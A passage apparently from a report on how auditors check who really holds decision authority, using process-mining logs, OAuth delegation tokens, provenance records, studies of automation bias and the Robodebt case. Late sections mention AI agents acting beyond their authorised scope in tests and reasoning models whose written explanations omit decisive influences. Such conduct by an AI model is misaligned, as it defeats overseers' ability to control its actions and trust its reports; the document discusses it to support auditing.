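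All four could be made more formal with little extra work. For the British banks, a useful first step would be a table with columns for the responsibility, its holder, the start date and the end date. A program could then find any prescribed responsibility that nobody held on a given day, even if the bank sent its updates only twice a year. The Paypers reports that the FCA has offered its own rulebook in machine-readable form since August 2026 and is working on ways to collect firms' data in that form too. A person would still need to read the letters to judge whether a senior manager took reasonable steps.

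## How does an auditor compare the record with what happened?

A written allocation of authority, such as a bank's Statement of Responsibilities, describes what should happen. To find out whether it did happen, an auditor has to compare the document with evidence of individual decisions. In the benefits office, this would take five steps:

1. *Fix the rules.* Find the version of each rule that was in force on the day of each decision. If the council raised the £500 limit to £600 on 16 June, a £550 suspension needed the manager's approval on 10 June but not on 20 June.
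2. *Obtain the logs.* Collect the computer records of scores, caseworkers' decisions, approvals and payments, preferably straight from the systems and not from the staff under audit.
3. *Match accounts to people and roles.* Establish who was using the account "tm04" on a given day, and whether that person was then a team manager or an authorised deputy.
4. *Test each case* against the rules.
5. *Investigate the exceptions*, because a departure from the written rule may have a good explanation.

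Many of the methods for these steps come from process mining, which uses computer logs to reconstruct how people and programs did their work.

### Building an event log

Jans, Alles and Vasarhelyi, in *Internal Auditing and Process Mining*, describe a log in which each entry records the case, the activity, the person who performed it and the time. The system writes these entries automatically, so they do not depend on what the person being audited chose to type.

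In one example, an invoice is dated 10 February, valued at $120 and signed by John. The log shows that Mike entered the invoice on 12 February with a value of $100, and that John raised the value to $120 one minute before he signed. An auditor with only the invoice would not see when it was really entered or that John had changed the value.

Jans and colleagues set aside the possibility that someone under audit alters the log. The benefits office can't set that possibility aside as easily if its supplier runs the scoring system and keeps the log, because the audit also covers the supplier's conduct.

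The auditor also has to choose what counts as a case. Treating each recommendation as a case is safer than treating each claimant as one, because with claimants an approval from May could appear to cover a second suspension in June.

### Scoring a departure from the model

Conformance is agreement between recorded events and the written model of how people should make decisions. *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (2025) describes three main groups of techniques for measuring it. Rule-based techniques test individual rules, such as "approval comes before payment stops". Token replay runs each case through the model and counts the points at which the model does not allow the next recorded step. Alignment looks for the path allowed by the model that most closely matches the case.

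An alignment consists of three kinds of move. In a synchronous move, the log and the model agree on a step. A log move is an event that the model did not expect, and a model move is a required step that is missing from the log. Here is one alignment for a £700 suspension that the manager approved too late:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | Recommend | Propose | – | Stop payment | Approve |
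| Model | Recommend | Propose | Approve | Stop payment | – |

Column 3 is a model move and column 5 is a log move. If each costs 1 and synchronous moves are free, this alignment costs 2. A program searches for the cheapest alignment and turns its cost into a score called *fitness*, which *Conformance checking* (2020), a literature review, found to be the most common measure in the field. *Process Mining Meets Visual Analytics* (2022) gives the formula:

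fitness = 1 − (cost of the best alignment ÷ cost in the worst case).

In the worst case nothing matches, so every event in the log and every step in the model counts as one mismatch. For the late approval, the worst case is 4 + 4 = 8 mismatches, so the fitness is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75.

Now suppose the manager never approved the suspension. The log has three events, and the only fault is one missing step. The fitness is 1 − 1/7 ≈ 0.86, so a suspension with no approval scores higher than one with a late approval.

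The auditor can correct this by changing the penalties. If a missing approval has a penalty of 5 and every other fault still has a penalty of 1, the unapproved suspension scores about 0.55. The suspension that was approved late scores about 0.83, because in the alignment with the lowest total penalty, the approval now matches and the payment stop is the misplaced step. Someone has to choose the 5 by judging how much approval matters.

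Standard conformance checking also considers only the order of steps, as *Declarative Guideline Conformance Checking of Clinical Treatments* (2022) points out, although logs often contain other data. A caseworker who approved her own £700 proposal would get a perfect score if the approval came at the right point. For decision rights, the auditor therefore needs rules about people as well. Let *p* be the person who proposed a large suspension, *m* the person who approved it, *tₘ* the time of approval and *tₓ* the time the payment stopped. The suspension conforms if:

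- *m* had the right to approve it at *tₘ*;
- *m* ≠ *p*;
- *tₘ* < *tₓ*.

### Exceptions and anomalies

A failed test is only a reason to look further. *Process Mining for Financial Auditing* (Jans and Eulerich, 2022) sorts deviations in an illustrative purchasing process into three classes. In 21% of cases, someone gave the second approval twice. The auditor can clear this as an *exception*, since an extra approval creates no risk. Another 16% have no record that goods arrived. This is only a *potential compliance issue*, because the company may have been buying services. A further 10% are *anomalies*, because the company paid without any approval and the auditor can think of no innocent explanation.

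The auditor then tests the innocent explanation for the middle group as a new rule. The rule is that if there is no receipt of goods, the purchase was for services. The auditor classes cases that satisfy the rule as exceptions and looks for another explanation for the rest. According to Jans and Eulerich, there are often too many deviations to do this in practice, so auditors examine a sample instead.

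### What auditors found in Vienna

Vienna's city audit office, the Stadtrechnungshof Wien, used process mining to examine purchasing at the city-owned company Wiener Stadtwerke, which recorded 2,550 orders worth about €21 million in 2019. The office concluded that purchasing was mostly in order but that the release of orders and invoices needed improvement. Two of the auditors, Handler and Preslmayr (2023), give a fuller account in *Case Study*, published on the blog of Fluxicon, a company that sells process-mining software.

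The company's rules required two people to release any order above €20,000, and all but one of these orders met the requirement. The system recorded two releases for the exception, but one of the two people had no authority to release an order of that size. A program that only counted releases would have missed the violation. Handler and Preslmayr do not give the number of orders above €20,000, so readers can't calculate an error rate.

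Other results show why the fifth step is necessary:

- 17% of invoiced orders had no release, but all of them were for office supplies, which did not need one.
- About 7% of cases began with an invoice and the order followed later, which indicated that some employees had bought things without authorisation.
- Staff had to check every invoice before payment, but the system did not consistently contain a record of these checks, so the auditors could not tell whether staff had made them.

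The audit covered every order instead of a sample, but not every step. Fluxicon's *Case Study* (2023), an earlier part of the same series, explains that employees obtained offers and checked incoming goods by hand or by email, which left no usable data. Because of such gaps and the complexity of the process, Handler and Preslmayr could not say definitively what percentage of cases followed the intended process. They could still answer narrower questions about releases, which matter most for decision rights.

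Jans and colleagues tested the separation of duties more directly at a European financial firm, using 10,000 purchase order lines. No one had both signed and released the same order. But in 21 cases, the person who released the order also recorded that the goods had arrived. This would let a dishonest employee order goods and confirm a delivery that never came. The firm's software did not enforce this separation.

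A later study at a global bank, *A Field Study on the Use of Process Mining of Event Logs* (Jans, Alles and Vasarhelyi, 2014), found unapproved payments and breaches of the separation of duties that the bank's internal auditors had missed in the same data. This is good evidence that process mining adds something to an ordinary audit, although the researchers themselves judged which transactions were relevant.

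### One month in the benefits office

Suppose that an auditor now tests the council's 400 recommendations for June.

| Test | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations that a caseworker confirmed | 396 of 400 | 99% |
| Large suspensions with the manager's approval at any time | 57 of 60 | 95% |
| Large suspensions with approval before the payment stopped | 52 of 60 | 87% |

The 52 suspensions in the last row conformed fully. In five other cases, the payment stopped before the manager approved, so the claimants went without money before anyone had the right to withhold it. The remaining three had no recorded approval. The manager may have approved them by telephone, but the auditor would need evidence of that, and the council's rules would have to allow it.

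The council could describe the same month more favourably. If every fault has a weight of 1, the average fitness of the 60 cases is 97%, because each faulty case still gets credit for the steps that matched. If the 336 smaller suspensions all followed the rules, 388 of the 396 suspensions, or 98%, conformed. Both figures are correct, but only the 87% measures how often managers approved large suspensions in time. The council should therefore choose the measure before the auditor calculates the results.

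The logs also record the time between a caseworker opening a recommendation and deciding on it. The median was 35 seconds. It would be hard to read a claimant's file in that time, and harder still to telephone her. But a caseworker might have read some files beforehand, and some cases might be obvious, so the figure doesn't prove that the reviews were careless, though it is a good reason to examine them.

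### Why 99% agreement proves little

The council might present the 396 confirmations as evidence that its software is accurate. They are equally consistent with reviewers who approve almost anything.

Let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong and *d* the share of wrong recommendations that caseworkers reject. Assume for now that they never reject a correct one. They rejected 4 of 400, so

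*e* × *d* = 0.01.

This is one equation with two unknowns, and very different offices satisfy it:

| | Wrong recommendations | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate software, attentive reviewers | 4 (*e* = 1%) | 4 (*d* = 100%) | 0 |
| Inaccurate software, inattentive reviewers | 80 (*e* = 20%) | 4 (*d* = 5%) | 76 |

In the second office, 76 people lose their payments by mistake every month. The decision logs would look the same in both offices, and a larger log would not help, because another year of 99% agreement would leave the same two unknowns. Successful appeals would provide some evidence, but many people with good grounds to appeal never do.

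### Planting known errors

To tell the two explanations apart, the council has to measure *d* directly. In July it adds 50 invented claims to the caseworkers' queue. Each comes with a recommendation to suspend and a file containing evidence that suspension would be wrong, such as a letter from a hospital. Because the claimants are fictional, nobody loses money if a caseworker misses the error. The caseworkers reject 20 of the recommendations and confirm 30, so they catch 40% of the errors.

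The result rules out the explanation that caseworkers catch nearly every error and find few only because the software makes few. It also allows a rough estimate for June. If *d* was also 0.4 that month, *e* was 0.01 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5%, so about ten recommendations were wrong, of which caseworkers caught four and missed six.

This estimate is uncertain, partly because it relies on only 50 planted errors. A 95% confidence interval for *d* runs from about 28% to 54%, so, taking the four rejections as given, the number of wrong recommendations in June could be from about 7 to 14. The planted errors may also have been easier to find than real ones. If caseworkers catch only 20% of real errors, there were 20 in June and they missed 16. Caseworkers who suspect a test may also read more carefully than usual.

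The 40% also doesn't measure the software's accuracy, because the council made up the errors. Measuring that would require experienced officers to decide a random sample of real claims again, without seeing the score or the first decision. Their decisions would also show whether caseworkers reject correct recommendations, which the calculation assumed they never do. The sample should include some of the 9,600 claims that scored below 0.8, because neither the June audit nor the planted errors provide any information about them.

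The test also does not show what caused the 30 misses. The caseworkers may have had too little time, the letter may have been on the last page of a long file, or they may have thought they were not supposed to overrule the software. The council would need a different remedy for each cause, so the auditor should interview the caseworkers before recommending more training.

### When an account no longer identifies the actor

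AI agents make the third step, matching accounts to people, much harder. Suppose the council gives the caseworkers an AI agent that collects documents and drafts decisions through their own accounts. An entry under a caseworker's name could then record her decision or the agent's, and some of the 35-second reviews may not have involved a person. The problem existed before AI. Jans and colleagues note that a user logs in once and does not identify herself again at every keystroke, so someone else could take her place. An agent could act in her place hundreds of times a day as part of normal work.

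An agent may also create sub-agents to do parts of a task. A sub-agent that exists for two minutes will probably not appear in the council's register of accounts, so the auditor finds an identifier that matches no registered account. The model behind an agent can change too. If the supplier replaces it on 12 June, the auditor may need to test the agent's decisions from before and after that date separately, which is possible only if the log includes the model's version.

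The usual kind of process model is also a poor standard for an agent. Kaptein and colleagues point out that an agent may take different steps each time it does the same task, and that the number of steps may range from a handful to thousands. An auditor can still test fixed rules, such as "no payment stops without approval", but there may be no single correct sequence to align the log with.

An auditor can detect some breaches only by combining the logs of several agents. In an example from Kaptein and colleagues, a bank must keep its advisers' confidential information away from its traders. An advisory agent reads about a pending deal and then delegates a task to a trading agent. Each agent's log contains only permitted steps, but the two logs together show that confidential information may have reached the trading side.

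In 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic acted outside their authorised scope during tests. In such cases, an auditor can use logs to identify which agents worked together, even if nobody had assigned them a joint task in writing.

### Credentials that name two parties

One remedy for shared accounts is a credential that names both the person with the authority and the program that is using it. OAuth is a widely used standard for giving programs limited access to accounts. An extension from 2020, *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, lets a program trade one digital token for another that is suited to a particular task. The central part of such a token might look like this:

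```
{
  "sub": "team-manager-04",
  "act": {
    "sub": "payments-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "claims-agent" }
  }
}
```

The first `sub`, for "subject", names the manager whose authority the program is using. The outer `act`, for "actor", names the program acting now, and the inner one names the program that acted before it. If the payment system copies all three names into its log, the auditor can see that the manager did not press the button herself.

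The standard also allows *impersonation*, in which the token identifies only the manager, so the program is indistinguishable from her. A council that wants an auditable record should forbid impersonation for any action that affects a payment.

Under the standard, a system must decide whether to allow an action by looking only at the subject and the current actor. Earlier actors are listed only for information. The chain of actors is therefore useful to an auditor afterwards, but it doesn't stop an unsuitable agent from starting a task and passing it to a suitable one.

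A token also doesn't show that the manager had the right to delegate this decision, or that she knew about this suspension. To check those points, an auditor needs the council's rules on delegation and a record of what she saw. Joshi and colleagues mention a proposal by South and others to extend OAuth with credentials for AI agents, but argue that the organisation's policy must still specify whose credentials count for which action.

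### Recording where a decision came from

A credential identifies the actors but not the information they used. To capture that information, an organisation can keep a provenance record, which traces how something came to exist. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published a common format for these records, called PROV, in 2013. PROV has three basic elements. An *entity* is a thing, such as a file or a score. An *activity* is something that happens over time. An *agent* is a person, organisation or program with some responsibility for an activity, so the term is much broader than "AI agent".

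The format links these elements with a small set of relations. For one claim in the benefits office, the record could include:

| Relation in PROV | Example |
|---|---|
| `used` | The scoring run used the claimant's file and version 7 of the model |
| `wasGeneratedBy` | The score of 0.86 came from that scoring run |
| `wasAttributedTo` | The 0.8 threshold came from the analytics unit |
| `wasAssociatedWith` | The caseworker carried out the review |
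| `actedOnBehalfOf` | The caseworker acted for the council |

The third row is useful because it leads back to the analytics unit. The unit was not in the chain of delegation because it never passed any authority to the software. A chain of information includes it because the software used the unit's threshold.

Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2019), in *Decision Provenance*, argue for applying this idea to whole systems. An automated decision often depends on data that passed through several organisations, and its result may be used in decisions elsewhere. They propose recording these flows so that an investigator can trace a decision back to its sources and forward to its effects. If the supplier discovered that version 7 had misread hospital records, the council could use the recorded flows to find every claimant whose score depended on that version.

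The record contains only what the contributing systems supply. If the supplier refuses to disclose its training data, an auditor cannot trace the chain past the supplier. A detailed history of each claimant's data is also itself sensitive, so the council would have to limit who can read it and how long it is kept.

### Are agents' logs complete enough?

In recent work on AI agents, Joshi and colleagues describe organisations in which separate teams own the model, the infrastructure and the policy, so nobody can reconstruct who authorised an action. They also cite an advisory in which American and allied security agencies attribute the problem to chains of decisions that nobody can reproduce. The agencies call for a durable record of what an agent did and under whose authority.

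Their own system, AgenticRei, partly does this. Its log identifies the version of the rules behind each decision, which would complete the auditor's first step automatically. But the log contains only the names of the attributes the system considered, not their values. For a suspension, it could show that the rule depended on the monthly amount without showing whether the amount was £450 or £650, so the auditor could not repeat the test from this log alone. Leaving out the values protects privacy, and the auditor could look them up in the payment system if it keeps old values.

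The log is also append-only, so the software adds entries without changing earlier ones. But it is not tamper-evident, so an administrator with enough access might alter it without leaving a trace. This is a serious weakness for an auditor who suspects the administrator. The council could reduce it by sending a copy of each entry to the audit committee's own storage as soon as the system writes it.

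### An agent's stated reasons

Many AI agents also write an explanation of their reasoning. The explanation may omit what influenced the answer, so an auditor can't assume it is equivalent to a caseworker's notes.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to the questions they gave to language models. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned it. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Newer models may do better or worse, and a hint in a test question is very different from a benefits claim. But the experiment shows that a plausible explanation can leave out a decisive influence, so an auditor should not accept an agent's explanation as proof of why it acted.

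Explanations are still useful because the auditor can test them against the log. If an agent wrote that it had checked for a hospital stay before recommending suspension, the log should contain an entry for opening the medical record. If that entry is missing, either the explanation is false or the log is incomplete, and the auditor has an exception to investigate.

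## When does someone other than the named decision-maker really decide?

An auditor can confirm that the team manager signed every large suspension without learning whether she decided any of them. Economists call the right to decide formal authority, and effective control over decisions real authority. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models how one person can hold formal authority while another holds real authority, and attributes this split to information. A superior can always overrule a subordinate, but she has little reason to do so if he knows much more than she does and wants roughly the same thing.

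### A signature without information

In the model, a subordinate looks for a project that his superior could approve. There are at least three candidates, which look identical until somebody investigates, and some are so bad that neither party would pick one blindly. The superior's own investigation succeeds with probability *E*, in which case she learns what every project is worth, and otherwise she learns nothing. The subordinate's investigation succeeds with probability *e*. There are then three possible outcomes:

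- with probability *E*, the superior is informed and picks the project she prefers;
- with probability (1 − *E*)*e*, only the subordinate is informed, so he proposes his favourite and she accepts it;
- with probability (1 − *E*)(1 − *e*), neither is informed and nothing goes ahead.

Suppose the manager in the benefits office investigates successfully 20% of the time and the caseworker 90% of the time. The manager then effectively decides 20% of cases. The caseworker effectively decides when the manager's investigation fails and the caseworker's succeeds, which has probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. In the remaining 8% of cases, there is no decision to sign. The manager therefore signs 92% of cases, more than four times the share she effectively decides.

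Open disagreement would be rare. If the two prefer the same outcome 95% of the time, the manager overrules an informed caseworker with probability 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.009, or less than once in a hundred cases. A manager who read nearly every file could overrule the caseworker just as rarely if they agreed more often.

It can be sensible for a superior to sign proposals she hasn't read. Suppose her own favourite project is worth *B* to her, and she can expect a fraction *α* of that from the subordinate's favourite. Before subtracting the cost of investigating, she expects *EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*, which is 88% of *B* when *α* = 0.95 but only 42% when *α* = 0.3. The subordinate has the same real authority in both cases, but the superior loses far more from it when their interests differ more.

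The model also assumes that the superior would rather accept the subordinate's favourite than do nothing. This may be false for suspensions, since wrongly stopping someone's rent money can be worse than paying a month too much. Aghion and Tirole point out that an uninformed superior can still use her formal right by refusing to sign until the subordinate produces evidence that rules out the harmful option. The manager could return any proposal without a record of a telephone call to the claimant. This works only if she can verify the evidence, so a caseworker's assurance that "all checks are complete" would not be enough.

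Closer supervision has a cost too. The subordinate chooses his effort so that

(1 − *E*)*b* = *g*′(*e*),

where *b* is his benefit from getting his favourite project and *g*′(*e*) is the cost to him of investigating slightly more. As *E* rises, he expects to be overruled more often and does less work. If the manager raised *E* to 0.6 and the caseworker's *e* fell to 0.4, the chance that at least one of them understood the case would drop from 92% to 76%. The manager would control more of the decisions, but the office would investigate fewer cases properly. Real authority moves back to the subordinate when the superior is overloaded, when a decision is urgent, or when several superiors must agree before anyone can intervene.

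Scoring software can take the subordinate's place. In the model, a subordinate who has learned nothing admits it and recommends inaction, but the benefits software scores every claim, including those it scores wrongly. A caseworker who accepts its recommendations unread therefore lacks the protection that the subordinate's admission provides.

### Keeping people attentive

Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, extended this kind of analysis to an organisation that must give either a person or an AI system the final say. The AI system's choices are closer to what the organisation wants, but a person without the final say has less reason to investigate. They conclude that when the organisation needs that person's effort, it is more likely to give the person the final say, invest less in making the AI reliable, and adopt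 an AI system that may be biased.

The equation for the subordinate's effort helps explain this result. If software in effect settles 95% of cases, a caseworker's investigation can matter in only 5% of them. If it settles 70%, her investigation can matter in 30%, so she has six times as much reason to investigate. Miller (2020), writing for Stanford's business school, likewise warns that giving AI systems too much authority can unintentionally reduce people's motivation.

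Whether less reliable software would help depends on how much more carefully caseworkers would check its recommendations. Suppose good software makes 10 wrong recommendations a month and inattentive caseworkers catch 20% of them, so 8 claimants lose money by mistake. Worse software makes 20 wrong recommendations. If caseworkers now catch 70%, the number of mistakes falls to 6, but if they catch only 50%, it rises to 10. Athey and colleagues' result is theoretical and provides no catch rates, so a council would find it hard to use it to justify buying worse software, especially when it could first try other ways to keep caseworkers attentive.

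### What reviewers do with recommendations

Many laws rely on a human reviewer to correct an algorithm's mistakes. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, a restriction that an organisation can avoid by adding a nominal reviewer. Fourteen emphasise human discretion. The other seven require "meaningful" human input, which generally means that reviewers can disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works and consider other relevant information. None of the seven defines precisely how much of this is enough.

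Green concluded that most research contradicts the assumption behind these policies. People often defer to an automated system and check less for themselves, a tendency called *automation bias*. Police in London, for instance, judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they actually were. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it, and explaining a recommendation has sometimes made people trust it more even when it was wrong.

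People also reject good advice. Judges in several parts of the United States frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a study of judges in Kentucky who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back to their earlier habits. An organisation that measures its reviewers only in the first month may therefore misjudge who decides a year later.

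#### Hiring and lending in Italy and Germany

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether 1,411 professionals in human resources or banking would correct a discriminatory system (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had already completed a timed addition task and decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if they chose well.

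The researchers divided the professionals into three groups. The first had no AI advice. The second saw grades from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality. The third saw grades from a "generic" system that used both and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told this group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were just as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, but they followed neither very closely. Even when the applicants' overall grades differed by two points, they chose the applicant with the higher grade only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Most would have earned more by always following the advice, so Gaudeul and colleagues describe their behaviour as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

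Even this weak influence reversed a gender bias. The professionals favoured women when they worked without AI, showed no preference with the fair system, and discriminated against women with the generic system. The fair system did not reduce nationality bias. EU Policy Lab (2025), which publicised the results for the Commission, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

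The experiment is good evidence that warning reviewers about a system's bias may not lead them to correct it. It is weaker evidence about benefits decisions, because the stakes were a few euros and the professionals had only six facts about each applicant, whereas a caseworker can read a file and telephone the claimant. But in interviews after the experiment, some of the professionals wanted more guidance on when to override the AI and worried that they never found out whether decisions were right, a problem shared by caseworkers who never hear the outcome of appeals.

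#### When review helps

Some reviewers do better. Green reports that staff using a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, were able to override many of its errors. He also cites experiments in which people made better use of an algorithm when they had to make a preliminary decision before seeing its suggestion. The benefits office could hide the recommendation until the caseworker has recorded her own view.

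*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that reported automation bias and four that did not. All four used experts on tasks that matched their work. Five of the nine used online workers, who had no stake in the task and a reason to finish quickly. The studies that found bias among experts doing realistic tasks had much weaker evidence. This pattern fits Aghion and Tirole's emphasis on incentives, though the Italian and German professionals worked in relevant fields and still failed to correct the discrimination.

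Explanations may help if they address the right question. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports an improvement in an experiment on parole decisions, whereas the results Green collected were discouraging. The experiment measured automation bias by how often participants agreed with the AI, but agreement is as ambiguous there as in the council's June figures.

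*Beyond accuracy* (2026), an exploratory study of AI in public services, points out that reviewers can correct only the outputs that a system routes to them. It recommends recording who can scrutinise an assessment and what triggers action.

Under some European and British guidance, a decision counts as solely automated if reviewers agree with the algorithm too often. The council's 99% agreement in June would raise the question of whether its decisions were solely automated. Green argues that ordering people to disagree more would not help, because their overrides are often worse than the algorithm's advice. He says officials who don't trust an algorithm without frequent overrides should improve it or stop using it. Before an agency uses an algorithm, he wants it to justify the choice in writing, with evidence that the proposed human review works, and to obtain public approval. A test with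 planted errors, like the council's in July, could supply some of that evidence.

His proposal would also make it harder to blame the employee closest to the error. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the system and the police chief all blamed the investigators. The chief had said the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators should have checked the match, but they had not chosen the system.

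### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows that people can lose control of decisions to a very basic program. The government began using it in 2015 to recover supposed overpayments of benefits, and it used simple arithmetic instead of machine learning. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) later called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (quoted in Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*). It had more than 500,000 victims, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

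#### How an average became a debt

Benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax office's data gave a total for the year. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the scheme dealt with this:

1. A program divided the person's yearly income by 26 to get a fortnightly average.
2. It compared the average with the earnings the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits.
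3. If the average was higher, the person had to show that they had not under-reported their income.
4. If they failed to do so, the agency demanded repayment.

Imagine a woman who earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no earnings while on them. Her income for the year was $26,000, an average of $1,000 a fortnight, so the program would calculate $13,000 of undeclared earnings over the 13 fortnights when she earned nothing. She would then have to find old payslips, possibly from as far back as 2010, or face a demand.

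None of these steps required an official to find out what she had earned in any particular fortnight. The agency formally issued the demand, but in practice the average determined the outcome unless she could disprove it. Whoever decided that an average was enough evidence had therefore decided a vast number of cases in advance.

#### Who approved it

The formal chain of approval is clear. The Department of Human Services (DHS) developed the proposal. In February 2015 the Minister for Social Services, Scott Morrison, authorised DHS to continue developing it in consultation with the Department of Social Services (DSS), which handled policy. Cabinet's Expenditure Review Committee approved it on 25 March, as part of one of 51 budget proposals from the social services portfolio.

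The committee resembled Aghion and Tirole's overloaded superior, but with less protection. Its papers omitted both the averaging and the legal obstacles to it, and the Royal Commission found that these omissions were apt to mislead Cabinet. The Commission also found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at DHS, knew about both and was central to drafting the wording. The committee had the right to reject averaging, but it could not use that right because it had not been told about the method. The officials who prepared the proposal therefore had real authority over the method.

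The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded in 2026 that Withnell had engaged in corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading DSS officers while the departments prepared the proposal. It found no corrupt conduct by Morrison or three senior officials whom the Royal Commission had also referred to it.

#### What happened to the warnings

Officials raised the legal problem before the scheme began. The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* says that in November 2014 David Mason, an acting director at DSS, wrote that averaging did not comply with the legislation, which required a fortnightly assessment. Two months later a colleague said that using the data this way would require a change in the law.

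DSS also had legal advice that a former director called "as definitive as I've ever seen". SBS reported that a DSS lawyer later found no evidence that her department had shared this advice with DHS before the scheme started. DHS sought its own legal advice three times in 2015 but never explicitly asked whether averaging was lawful.

By January 2017 the scheme faced heavy public criticism. An in-house lawyer told a senior colleague that the arguments for averaging were "weak" and urged the department to consult the Australian Government Solicitor, as InDaily's *Govt robodebt legal advice ‘lame, unconvincing’* (2023) reports. The same month Serena Wilson, a senior DSS official, met representatives of the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who was investigating the scheme, but did not mention the 2014 advice. In April the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was operating lawfully. The National Anti-Corruption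 Commission found that Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, and that this too was corrupt conduct. It referred neither Wilson nor Withnell for prosecution because there was too little admissible evidence.

The department also avoided a court ruling. According to InDaily's *Department ignored legal advice on robodebt* (2022), it used the person's actual income to recalculate the debt in a test case instead of letting the case proceed. The department had received adverse legal advice eight months before the government scaled back the scheme in November 2019. The government eventually cancelled the debts that relied on averaging and repaid the money it had wrongly recovered.

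#### Would a correct chart have helped?

A responsibility matrix with rows for developing, approving and running the scheme could have been accurate and still made no difference, because the departments already knew that Cabinet approved budget measures. A useful matrix would have needed a much narrower row, for deciding that an average is enough evidence of a debt. If that row had given DSS's lawyers a veto, their advice could have stopped the scheme in 2015.

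A duty to attach the legal advice to the Cabinet papers would also have helped, because the committee could have read it instead of relying on a summary. TSB's board similarly lacked the supplier's letter. But a program that checks for an attachment doesn't verify that the advice answers the right question.

These measures would have made deception harder without preventing it. The Ombudsman eventually received the 2014 advice with a false explanation that it concerned a different proposal. The Royal Commission found that officials had deliberately withheld the original instructions to the lawyers, which would have shown that the explanation was false. A stronger rule would require departments to hand over both the advice and the instructions. The National Anti-Corruption Commission made no recommendations because the government had already carried out those of the Royal Commission on budget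 procedures and on how agencies respond to the Ombudsman.

### Structures for show

Robodebt involved deception, but a chart can also differ from practice when nobody intends to mislead. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt many formal structures because funders, regulators and the public expect them. The structures make an organisation look legitimate, whether or not they help it do its work. If they fit the work badly, staff do the job in whatever way is practical, and their superiors avoid inspecting it closely. Meyer and Rowan called this separation of formal structure from practice *decoupling*.

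Michael Power, a professor of accounting, applied a similar argument to auditing in *The Audit Society* (1997). Auditors often check an organisation's systems of control instead of the underlying work, so the organisation has a reason to produce records that are easy to audit. For example, the council could add a box to its software labelled "I have considered all the evidence". Caseworkers would tick it 400 times a month, and an auditor could report full compliance even if the caseworkers still spent 35 seconds on each case.

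Aghion and Tirole's explanation suggests a different remedy from Meyer and Rowan's. If caseworkers defer to the software because they lack time to become informed, smaller caseloads should help. If the review exists mainly to reassure outsiders, they may spend the extra time on other work unless someone examines their reviews. The council could test which explanation fits by halving one team's caseload and comparing how many planted errors that team and the others catch.

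Formal allocations are still useful, because critics can enforce even one that an organisation adopted for show. Australian law required officials to assess income fortnightly. Officials ignored this requirement for years, but it allowed the Federal Court to find the scheme unlawful. If the law had not specified a method, critics could still have called income averaging cruel, but their legal case would have been much weaker.

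Enforcement came far too late for many people, partly because the department had kept the question out of court. A written rule is useful to critics only if they can get evidence that someone broke it and take that evidence to a body with the power to act. Under the benefits office's rule, a caseworker decides on each recommendation, so a claimant is entitled to ask whether one really did. To get an answer, she would need access to the log that shows the 35 seconds, and a tribunal or ombudsman willing to ask what the caseworker had read in that time.

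## What can a written scheme of authority not settle in advance?

The Robodebt officials ignored a rule that already settled how to assess income, but even an organisation whose staff follow every rule will meet questions that its rules leave open. Better drafting makes this rarer, but nobody can list every future case, people who turn the same text into code interpret it differently, and for some systems of delegation no program can always work out who might end up with a right.

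### Who decides what the document leaves out?

Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, asked what a company gains by buying its supplier instead of signing a contract with it. They argue that a contract can list some rights, but that it would be too expensive to list what each party may do in every possible circumstance. Somebody must still decide whatever the contract omits. Grossman and Hart call the power to decide a *residual right of control*, and they define ownership as the purchase of these rights.

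In their example, a publisher hires a printer to produce a fixed number of copies of a book. The publisher then learns that another print run would be profitable. If the contract doesn't provide for one, the owner of the press decides whether it goes ahead.

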